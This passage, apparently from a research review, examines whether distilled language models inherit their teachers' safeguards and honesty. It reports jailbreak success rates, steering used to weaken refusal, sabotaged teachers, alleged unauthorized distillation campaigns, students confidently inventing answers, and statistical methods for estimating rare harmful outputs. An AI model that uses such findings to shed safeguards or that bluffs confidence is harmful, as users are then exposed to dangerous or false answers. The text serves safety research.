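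Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may have compounded one another. The best supported is that many of o1-mini's responses weren't plain refusals. A judge model classed 57% as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, such as responses that handled a risky role-play or discussed controversial history but stayed just on the safe side. A student could learn from these to engage with a sensitive topic without learning where o1-mini would stop. When the researchers trained only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than before distillation, and Gemma's decline in safety shrank by more than half. But this filter also removed the remaining 10% of responses and left a much smaller dataset. Training on a random subset of the same size would show how much of the improvement came from removing boundary cases.

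A second proposed cause is that distillation amplified o1-mini's own weaknesses. The results don't distinguish this from other causes, because Gemma could have failed on all those additional prompts for reasons unrelated to o1-mini's mistakes.

The third is forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites a student's earlier safety training. Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 5 to 8 points, so the training damaged other abilities. But math scores stayed low in the students trained only on simple refusals, and two of those students became safer. General forgetting therefore doesn't necessarily reduce safety.

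Part of Qwen's increase in unsafe answers may have come from learning to write better Swahili, since its failure rate in Swahili had been low partly because it could barely write the language. Before distillation, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid, meaning they were irrelevant or didn't form natural sentences. Afterward its Swahili was somewhat more coherent, and unsafe answers increased about as much as invalid ones decreased.

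The problem also appeared in larger students and without LoRA. Unsafe answers rose by 8.4 percentage points for Llama-2-13B, 6.8 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B. Training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights still gave an unsafe-answer rate of 19.8%.

### Teaching the reason along with the refusal

Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, is meant to teach a model why it should refuse. A teacher receives each prompt with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning, then answers. The developer then removes the policy and trains the student on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so that the student learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

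Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested distillation with seven teachers and six smaller or less capable students and found that it helped. An automated attacker that kept revising its requests succeeded 68% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 18% against a distilled version. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rate fell from 88% to 68%.

Choosing a safer teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students' safety did not rise in proportion to the teachers' size or safety. The safety gap between teacher and student remained after further training with reinforcement learning.

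The students probably didn't copy most of their failures from the teacher, because a filter had screened the teacher's responses for harmful content before training. Many failures were also due to chance. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each prompt, students gave mostly safe answers to many of the prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer in a single sample.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, they compared each student with the same model before distillation, called its base model. For an answer $y$ with $L$ tokens, they computed

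$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \text{KL}\big(q_{\text{after}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, q_{\text{before}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

where $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$ are the next-token probabilities before and after distillation. This average tended to be lower for unsafe answers, so the student's probabilities had changed less there. The models' internal activity at the end of an answer showed the same pattern more clearly.

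Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to select safer answers. From eight sampled answers, they picked the one whose internal activity least resembled the base model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28–35% on three jailbreak tests, while picking at random made almost no difference. However, scores also fell by 8% on math and 11% on general knowledge.

They conclude that the unsafe answers come from the base model. The evidence fits this but doesn't prove it. Distillation taught the students to write refusals with explicit reasoning about policies, so their refusals would differ from what the base model would have written regardless of where the unsafe answers come from. A more direct check would be to see whether the base model gives the same unsafe answers to the same prompts.

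If they are right, improving the teacher may hardly help. Suppose a student responds like its teacher 90% of the time and like its base model 10% of the time, and that the teacher fails in 0.1% of samples and the base model in 40%. The student's failure rate is then

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 4.09\%$$

The base model accounts for 98% of these failures, so even a perfect teacher would lower the rate only to 4.0%. This is the fourth outcome, in which the student has failures that don't come from the teacher. An outside observer could think the student had inherited the teacher's rare failures and made them 40 times as common.

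Leftover behavior can't explain the 21.6% failure rate of Zhang and colleagues' Gemma student, however. The teacher failed 3.1% of the time and the base model 5.0%, so any mixture of the two would fail at a rate between those figures. Training must have weakened a safeguard the student already had.

### A teacher that refused harmless requests

A student can also avoid a teacher's typical behavior. Li and colleagues used steering to build teachers that refused almost everything, whereas König and colleagues had used it to weaken refusal. They then trained the unmodified model as the student. The table shows how often each version refused 805 harmless prompts, and how often it gave unsafe answers on average across seven safety tests:

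| Model | Harmless refused: original | Teacher | Student | Unsafe answers: original | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 98.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 96.5% | 2.7% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 100% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

One teacher refused to say who Larry Page is, on the grounds that it couldn't help with hacking or fraud. Its student answered normally.

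Several parts of the design limited what the students could pick up. They trained on only 100 prompts, all harmful, so they never saw the teacher refuse a harmless one. They wrote the training text themselves. And the loss covered only a set $S$ of 50 tokens associated with refusing:

$$\text{loss at one position} = \sum_{v \in S} q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability and $q$ the student's. Because the sum leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, it isn't a complete KL, and matching the teacher doesn't minimize it. The derivative of each term is $\log(q/p) + 1$, which is zero when $q = p/e$. A student that minimized this loss perfectly would give each refusal token only about 37% of the teacher's probability.

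The students therefore also inherited only part of the wanted behavior. The two Qwen students gained the most safety, but they also refused nearly twice as many harmless prompts as before, an increase of only 11 and 14 prompts out of 805. The Llama students, which trained at a tenth of the learning rate, changed less on both measures. The design may have prevented excessive refusal partly by keeping the overall change small.

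In one variant, Li and colleagues selected the tokens using responses from the original Llama-3-8B instead of the steered teacher. Most of these were line breaks and other formatting, and the student learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing. Its rate of unsafe answers on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%, even though its teacher refused nearly everything.

### A model as its own teacher

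In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on the same problem as Zhang and colleagues. They also took their training prompts from XSafety and tested on MultiJail, but their students became much safer.

The researchers used two copies of one model. For a request in Javanese, the student copy receives only the Javanese text. The teacher copy also receives an English version and an instruction to reason in English, then answer in Javanese. The student learns to respond in Javanese as the model already does when it has the English version. The researchers tried both teacher-written and student-written training text, using reverse KL with extra weight on tokens where the teacher was confident and the student disagreed.

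| Model | Original | Teacher | Student, teacher-written text | Student, student-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 5.7% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

These failure rates include invalid answers as well as unsafe ones, so they aren't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' figures. Counting invalid answers matters most for Qwen3-8B. With student-written text, it failed on 67.6% of the Swahili prompts, but 61.0% of its answers were invalid and only 6.7% were unsafe. Its average failure rate over the other nine languages was 3.6%.

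The students' failure rates didn't closely match their teachers'. The Llama-2 student trained on its own text failed about eight times as often as its teacher, while both Llama-3 students failed less often than theirs. Reverse KL may have helped the Llama-3 students by favoring the teacher's typical refusals. It can't be the whole explanation, because a student trained with forward KL also failed less often than the teacher, with a failure rate of 2.7%.

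Using one model in both roles meant the student didn't have to imitate a more capable model's judgment or style. Keeping the teacher fixed also mattered. When Qin and colleagues moved the teacher's weights 5% of the way toward the student's at each update, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose to 35.5%, well above its starting rate. They warn that a student could inherit or amplify the failures of a teacher with weak safeguards. Their main experiments don't test this, since every teacher was much safer than the original model.

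Another variant supports the idea that learning a refusal phrase differs from learning a reason to refuse. When the teacher received a finished refusal instead of the English request and the instruction to reason, the Llama-3 student's failure rate rose from 2.0% to 11.6%. Its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48% to 19%.

But training on another model's refusals didn't always backfire. As a comparison, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on safe responses from GPT-4o, and three of them failed less often. Llama-3's failure rate fell from 21.2% to 8.5%, although its knowledge score also fell, to 18%. GPT-4o had instructions to refuse unsafe requests and explain why, so it may have produced fewer of the borderline answers that seem to have harmed Zhang and colleagues' student models.

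### Do models distilled without permission keep the safeguards?

In February 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI argued that models distilled without permission tend to lose the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said the resulting models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards". OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that safeguards are often lost when developers copy capabilities through distillation (Taipei Times, 2026).

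Others attributed the problem to the student's developer. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, a White House memo said that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from models. That is a decision rather than a failure of imitation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) described copying capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards", which emphasizes what the new developer fails to build.

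These companies have an interest in the claim. They compete with the labs they accuse, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The post gives no refusal rates for the distilled models. No published independent test seems to compare their safeguards with Claude's and isolate the effect of distillation. Such a test would be hard for outsiders to do because a lab can add its own safety training after distillation.

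The experiments make the companies' prediction plausible. According to Anthropic, the campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, and such data would contain few refusals of dangerous requests. Even students trained on thousands of refusals sometimes became less safe. Some safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests, are also outside the model, and a student can't acquire them by imitating answers.

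Another risk is that a student trained on its teacher's hidden reasoning might learn what the teacher declined to tell the user. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract this reasoning from its models, and noted that it can contain information withheld from the final answer.

But the evidence doesn't show that distillation generally removes safeguards. Student models became safer through distillation in studies by Li and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues, and Tang and Yen found that correct answers to science questions can pass on a cautious disposition. The result also depends on what a developer chooses to copy. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using distillation to add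 restrictions.

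## Why copied honesty can fail in the student

Whether a model should refuse a request depends mostly on the request, so if a student repeats word for word its teacher's refusal to explain how to build a bomb, its answer is as safe as the teacher's. But whether an assertion is honest also depends on what the model making it has learned. A teacher that has learned the boiling point of an obscure compound can honestly state it without hedging. If the student copies that confidence without having learned the number, it presents a guess as fact, which is dishonest even if the guess is right.

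### One hundred questions

Suppose a developer tests both models on 100 factual questions that weren't in the training data. The teacher answers 90 correctly and responds "I don't know" to the other 10. The student has the knowledge to answer only 60 of those 90, but it has copied the teacher's pattern perfectly, so it answers the remaining 30 too and responds "I don't know" only to the same 10 as the teacher.

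| Questions | Teacher | Student that copies the pattern | Student that is honest about its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 that both know | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| 30 that only the teacher knows | Answers | Makes something up | Admits ignorance |
| 10 that neither knows | Admits ignorance | Admits ignorance | Admits ignorance |

The student that copies its teacher gives 90 confident answers, but 30 of them are guesses. It admits ignorance 10 times when it should have done so 40 times.

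The student didn't inherit these 30 failures, since the teacher's answers were all true. If the teacher also had two facts wrong, the student might learn those two errors, and the developer could catch them by fact-checking the teacher's training answers. Fact-checking wouldn't prevent the 30 failures, because the teacher's answers to that kind of question are true. So copying its teacher's typical behavior exactly can cause a student to fail in ways the teacher doesn't.

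Copied admissions of ignorance can be wrong too. If the teacher didn't know four of the 60 facts the student knows, the student would make up 34 answers and also say "I don't know" to four questions it could have answered.

### The 2024 experiments

Researchers suspected early on that training a model on answers from a better-informed speaker teaches it to hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Gao in 2021 and to Schulman and Goldberg in 2023, among others. When a training answer contains a fact the model doesn't know, the loss still rewards the model for producing it. Memorizing the fact helps only with that example, but a habit of confidently producing answers of the right form helps with every example. The model then answers new questions in the same confident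 way, even when it doesn't know the facts.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions with correct answers, varying how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the ones it already knew. Once it had learned them, it did worse on other questions. Across all their runs, a simple formula fitted test accuracy well:

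$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the corresponding share for new facts. In the example, two-thirds of the 90 answers are known and one-third are new. With those proportions, the formula gives 41.8% when the model has learned only the known facts and 39.0% when it has learned everything.

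One model was trained only on facts that were new to it. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, it scored 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% if training continued until it had learned the whole dataset. By then it had begun to make up answers to questions it could once answer. The training answers came from a database and included no admissions of ignorance, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when a student copies those too.

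Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model answers unfamiliar questions with a "blind guess", based on the mix of responses it saw in training for questions it couldn't answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia in three ways. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" replaced the answers to training questions that were unfamiliar to this particular model, it increasingly admitted ignorance instead. A third model saw equally many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned without regard to what it knew, and its answers didn't vary with familiarity.

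A teacher's admissions of ignorance probably fall between the last two cases, since facts that a large model doesn't know are usually unknown to a small one too. In the example, the student's blind guess on its 40 unfamiliar questions would favor answering over "I don't know" by 30 to 10. It would admit ignorance on a random quarter of them and make up about 30 answers, as before, but seven or eight of those answers would be to questions that the teacher had declined.

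The sampling temperature could change this result. If the made-up answers begin with many different names, "I don't know" may be the most likely opening even at 25%, and a student at temperature zero would output it for all 40. If the made-up answers all begin with "The answer is", the same student would make up an answer for all 40.

### Tests on distilled models

This problem may affect small reasoning models, which developers often train on a large model's reasoning. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five such students on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Every student had lower average accuracy than the model it started from. Most of the drops were under 3 points, but a student based on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 35.2% to 25.6%. On SimpleQA, this student answered 3.9% of questions correctly, while its teacher,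 DeepSeek-R1, answered 28.5%. The difference in knowledge between real teachers and students can therefore be much larger than in the example.

However, accuracy doesn't show whether a student bluffed or admitted ignorance. Yao and colleagues also found that distilled students were worse calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were a poorer match for their actual chance of being right. The students' internal activity had also lost some of its information about whether an answer was uncertain. A student can hardly report its ignorance if training has damaged the signal it needs to do so. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) likewise found that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning hallucinated much more on three other tests.

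Students can pick up overconfidence from the teacher as well. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% on multiple-choice questions but was right only 44.7% of the time. After logit distillation, its student had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. A small classifier trained on the teacher's internal activity gave much better calibrated probabilities (52% confidence, 50.3% accuracy), and a second student trained on those probabilities had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy. The teacher's token probabilities therefore caused much of the first student's overconfidence. The second student was still 6 points too confident even though its source was nearly calibrated, as one would expect if it also copied confidence that its own knowledge didn't justify.

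Other results suggest that students don't simply inherit their teacher's calibration. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that students trained only on a small teacher's top choice were overconfident, but with larger teachers they became underconfident on some predictions. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that each student's answers vary too little, while students of the same teacher differ a lot from one another. Two students could therefore contradict each other with equal confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the question is largely untested for agents.

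### A teacher that has seen the answer

Self-distillation can also create a knowledge gap if only the teacher copy of the model is given a worked solution or other help. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence after each answer. They argued that this kind of self-distillation makes students overconfident because a teacher given the solution is almost always confident.

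Their results only partly support this. On science questions, self-distillation from demonstrations raised Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%, as predicted. But its accuracy rose more, from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The paper's text says that such gaps grew, but its table shows them shrinking. A test of software tool use provides better evidence. Training reduced the chance that a correct answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one from 39.6% to 8.5%, making the model's stated confidence almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

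Doubt can also disappear from the reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" in a model's solutions to math problems. Showing the model the full solution cut the average from 182.5 to 8.8 per response. The responses were also much shorter, but even per thousand tokens the count fell by about two-thirds. After training on 800 of these confident, correct solutions, a student's score on a math competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%, while a student trained on solutions written without that help scored 51.0%. This result is mainly about reasoning, since "wait" prompts the model to check its work and isn't a warning to the user that the answer is uncertain.

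### Questions that nobody could answer

Admissions of ignorance can transfer well when the teacher has no information that the student lacks. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) used math problems that omit a necessary fact, such as a problem about the cost of a phone call that never states the initial rate. Qwen3-4B often identified the missing rate in its reasoning, then made one up and answered anyway. The teacher was the same model with a two-sentence instruction to abstain if a question was unanswerable. The student trained without the instruction, using on-policy reverse KL, for ten updates on the phone problem alone.

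Correct handling of unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, above the teacher's 74.8%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored brought no improvement. The gain also depended on the student's size. A 1.7-billion-parameter student reached only 64.1%, below its own teacher.

Students also surpassed their teachers in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026), which tested them on questions about a short passage, including some the passage doesn't answer. The Qwen3 students correctly abstained on 71.59% of the unanswerable questions, more often than either of their two teachers.

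In both cases, no one has the missing information, so "this can't be answered" is as correct from the student as from the teacher. Such questions are closer to refusals than to the 30 questions in the example. Even so, the student doesn't automatically learn to give that answer. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, used questions that invite a stereotype but give no basis for choosing a person, so "unknown" is correct. Where the original small models reliably chose "unknown", distilled versions kept slightly fewer of those answers than versions fine-tuned on human-written text. The difference was only a few points and must be measured carefully, because rerunning one model without any further training changed up to 27% of its "unknown" answers to stereotypes.

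### Students of sabotaged teachers

Zhan and colleagues also studied how distillation can make a student hallucinate. Their most dramatic examples come from teachers that they deliberately made hard to copy. They used reinforcement learning to reward a teacher both for correct answers and for writing text to which a smaller model would assign low probability. The teacher remained accurate, scoring 83.9% on commonsense questions, but the score of its Qwen3-1.7B student fell from 74.4% to 26.3%.

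Zhan and colleagues found that the student often wrote fluent, confident falsehoods in response to factual questions it had been able to answer before distillation. It might answer a question correctly at least once in 16 tries, but it seldom did so in most of the tries, which is the pattern guessing would produce. They suggest that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teacher for guessing and that the student inherited this overconfidence. They didn't test that explanation, and the sabotage could have caused the guessing by itself.

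On reasoning problems, students reached the correct answer, started an unnecessary check with words like "Wait, let me verify", and then switched to a wrong answer. When the teachers continued from the same point, they kept the correct answer 89–95% of the time. The students had learned the habit of checking without the ability to check reliably, so a student that expresses more doubt is not necessarily more honest.

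The researchers' findings about ordinary teachers may matter more for developers. For each question, the researchers compared right and wrong answers written by the student to see which one on-policy distillation would penalize less. On a set of graduate-level questions, the wrong answer got the smaller penalty 59.7% of the time with an ordinary Qwen3-8B teacher and 65.6% of the time with a 32B teacher. Length may explain part of this, because the penalty adds up over tokens and tends to be larger for longer answers. Still, the more knowledgeable 32B teacher didn't give more truthful feedback on this test.

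### Where a student learns to hesitate

In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy distillation teaches students a kind of uncertainty, which might seem to help with honesty. At each token of a solution, they measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high where several continuations are plausible. They call the sequence of these values the entropy shape, and they compare a student's with its teacher's using the ordinary correlation between the two sequences. In one example, the correlation rose from 0.85 before distillation to 0.99 after.

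To test whether this mattered, they built an artificial teacher that kept the student's own ranking of tokens but adjusted the temperature at every position to match a better model's entropy. This teacher had no knowledge the student lacked, yet it raised the student's average math score by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 for the better model. It also made little difference whether the teacher could solve the training problems. Students gained slightly more from problems it had failed than from those it had solved.

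These results are about reasoning, and Yang and colleagues tested only math, with students that had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Next-token entropy mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording or about which method to try. The correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of entropy, so a student with half its teacher's entropy at every position would still correlate perfectly with it.

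If the effect did extend to factual questions, it could make the student less honest. On the 30 questions that only the teacher can answer correctly, the teacher's entropy is low when it names the answer. A student that learned to have low entropy at the same points would give an answer confidently without having learned the correct one.

### Fitting the answers to the student

A developer could instead adjust the training answers to what the student knows. They would keep the teacher's answers to questions the student can answer, like the 60 in the example, and replace the rest with "I don't know". Kang and colleagues' second model is direct evidence that this works on short trivia questions.

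The main difficulty is finding out what the student knows. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 170 answers to each question, or 1.7 million for a dataset of 10,000. Taking fewer samples requires less compute but misses weak knowledge. With eight tries, a student that gets a question right 10% of the time has a 43% chance of never getting it right. The developer also has to decide how often the student must answer a question correctly to count as knowing the answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, training only on facts that the model always got right gave 40.5% accuracy, while training on facts that it got right some of the time gave 43.6%. The student's knowledge also changes during training, so the labels for what it knows can go out of date.

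Zhang and colleagues' method keeps the answer but replaces the stated confidence with the student's own success rate over several attempts. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, confidence fell to 38.2%, while accuracy was about the same as with ordinary self-distillation, at 50.0%. The student became underconfident, but the error in its confidence was much smaller than before. Eight attempts per question were enough, and some training methods generate them anyway. However, the method requires checking whether each attempt is correct, which is easy for a multiple-choice question but hard for a biography.

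Another option is to adjust the teacher. Zhan and colleagues reversed their sabotage, training teachers to write text to which a small model assigns higher probability. Their Qwen student's accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose to 54.6%, from 45.7% with ordinary on-policy distillation. Adjusting the teacher took 141.5 GPU-hours, compared with 196.8 for an on-policy distillation run and 9.8 for ordinary fine-tuning, though one adjusted teacher can train many students. But the adjusted teacher was also more accurate than the original, which may explain part of the gain. They also didn't measure whether the student became better at admitting ignorance.

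Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data can backfire. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that models trained to abstain may do it too often or keep hallucinating. When Rath added examples of declining, students chose "unknown" on up to 95% of science questions, though it was never the right answer. Without that option, they answered as accurately as the original model, so they had learned to pick "unknown" when it was available, even if they knew the answer.

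## How to test what a student has inherited

Most safety tests collect one response per prompt, which shows a model's typical behavior but reveals little about its rare failures. If a teacher complies with dangerous requests in 0.1% of samples and its student does so in 0.05%, a test of 300 prompts will record no failures from either model about 64% of the time. At temperature zero, it will never record any.

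Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such tests miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They took each model's answer at temperature 0, then sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. They used a judge model to decide which answers were harmful.

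| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts requests that drew at least one harmful answer, so it isn't a failure rate. A request that draws one harmful answer in 10,000 samples on average has a 63% chance of being counted. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would also put 63% of requests in that column, even for a perfectly safe model. But the judge can't have erred that often on every model, because it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo. Repeated sampling also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of samples per request reached about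 1,000, and to more after that.

### What zero failures rule out

If a model fails at rate $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent samples is $(1-r)^n$, the same formula as for a failure that is missing from the training data. For 3,000 samples, this chance drops to 5% when

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 samples can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A student that fails in 0.05% of samples would pass this test 22% of the time. To lower that limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million samples without a failure.

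The limit applies to the average rate over whatever the developer sampled. If the 3,000 samples are 30 answers to each of 100 prompts, up to about 3% of prompts could still cause a failure every time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for related observations like these. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correction tripled the margin of error.

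### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may test 1,000 prompts while users send millions, and some of the users' prompts will trigger failures more reliably than any prompt in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict how reliably the worst of those prompts will trigger failures.

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability $p$ that a response is a failure.
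2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected from users, and convert the score back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, predicts this straight line for the upper end of many distributions.

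A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a failure probability of at least one in a million, and the worst prompt has one in 10,000. Between these points, $-\log p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. On a straight line it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts | Predicted failure probability on the worst prompt |
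|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

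Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated a failure. Forecasts of whether the worst prompt would produce a failure in more than half of its samples were right 75% of the time.

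The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times more prompts than the test contained. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further, but they didn't check it on billions of prompts. They also assumed that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains.

A developer could use the same prompts to make this forecast for both teacher and student. Two models with the same average failure rate can have quite different worst prompts, and a student whose forecast line rises faster than its teacher's will look worse in use than it did in testing. But the forecast depends on only ten prompts, so it can't replace an estimate of the average rate.

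### Sampling from a less safe version

Jones and colleagues' first step takes a lot of compute if it requires thousands of samples for every prompt. Angell and colleagues reduced the compute needed with importance sampling, which means drawing samples from a model that fails more often and correcting for the difference.

They made the less safe version by steering, much as König and colleagues had weakened refusal in their teachers. To keep it close to the original, they could either have it write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, or mix the two models' probabilities at every token. They chose the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

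Let $m(y)$ be the probability that the tested model gives response $y$, and $u(y)$ the probability that the less safe version does. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. With $k$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the less safe version, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{m(y_i)}{u(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Each failure counts for less than one to the extent that the less safe version produces it too often.

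As an example, let the tested model comply in 0.1% of samples and the less safe version in 20%, and let every harmful response be exactly 200 times as likely under the less safe version. About 100 of 500 samples will then be failures, each with a weight of 1/200, and the estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{500} \times 100 \times \frac{1}{200} = 0.1\%$$

With 500 samples, direct sampling would find no failures 61% of the time. In this ideal case, it would need about 125,000 samples, or 250 times as many, to be equally precise.

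In practice, the method needed only 10 to 20 times fewer samples, because steering doesn't raise the probability of every harmful response equally. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. They compared their estimates with direct sampling of 10,000 responses per prompt, which is itself imprecise, since ten failures in 10,000 samples are consistent with any rate from 0.048% to 0.18%. They also left out prompts for which direct sampling found no failures, so the comparison can't confirm the method's very small estimates, one of which was five in a trillion.

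The method is unreliable when the less safe version seldom produces some of the tested model's failures. Suppose half of the 0.1% failure rate comes from an unusual kind of compliance that steering makes less likely, and the less safe version produces it only once in 10,000 samples. Each instance then has a weight of 5. In 95% of tests with 500 samples, no instance appears, and the estimate is about 0.05%, half the true rate. In nearly all the other tests, one appears, and the estimate is about 1%, ten times the true rate. The average over many tests is still correct, but that doesn't help a developer much if they run only one. Stronger steering finds more failures but also makes the weights more uneven.

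Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) found larger errors in a later comparison, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They tested the method on three categories of harmful request with a Llama model and 1,024 samples. Averaged over five runs, its estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. On a tiny model that writes children's stories, where toxic stories occurred about once in 80,000 samples, the estimates varied more from run to run than estimates from direct sampling would have. The developer also has to decide before sampling what counts as a failure. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity afterward and reused the same samples, the error rose from 3% to 58%.

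Their alternative doesn't need a less safe version of the model. The tested model writes many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, software groups the unfinished responses by the model's internal activity or by how harmful they look so far, then copies those in rare groups and drops some in common ones. It adjusts the responses' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The errors on the three Llama categories fell to between 14% and 26%, and the errors after widening the definition of toxicity were mostly below 3%. But these errors are for estimates averaged over several runs. In the rarest story test, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and a typical single run was still off by more than the rate it was estimating.

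Whether it is worse to underestimate or overestimate a failure rate depends on the decision. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that some estimators tend to return zero for very rare outputs while others overestimate them, and that the best choice depends on which mistake would be worse. When a developer compares a teacher with its student, an estimator that is too low for one model and too high for the other can also show a difference that doesn't exist.

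### Which models to compare

A failure rate for the student doesn't explain where the failures come from. For that, a developer needs several models, all tested on the same prompts with many random samples per prompt:

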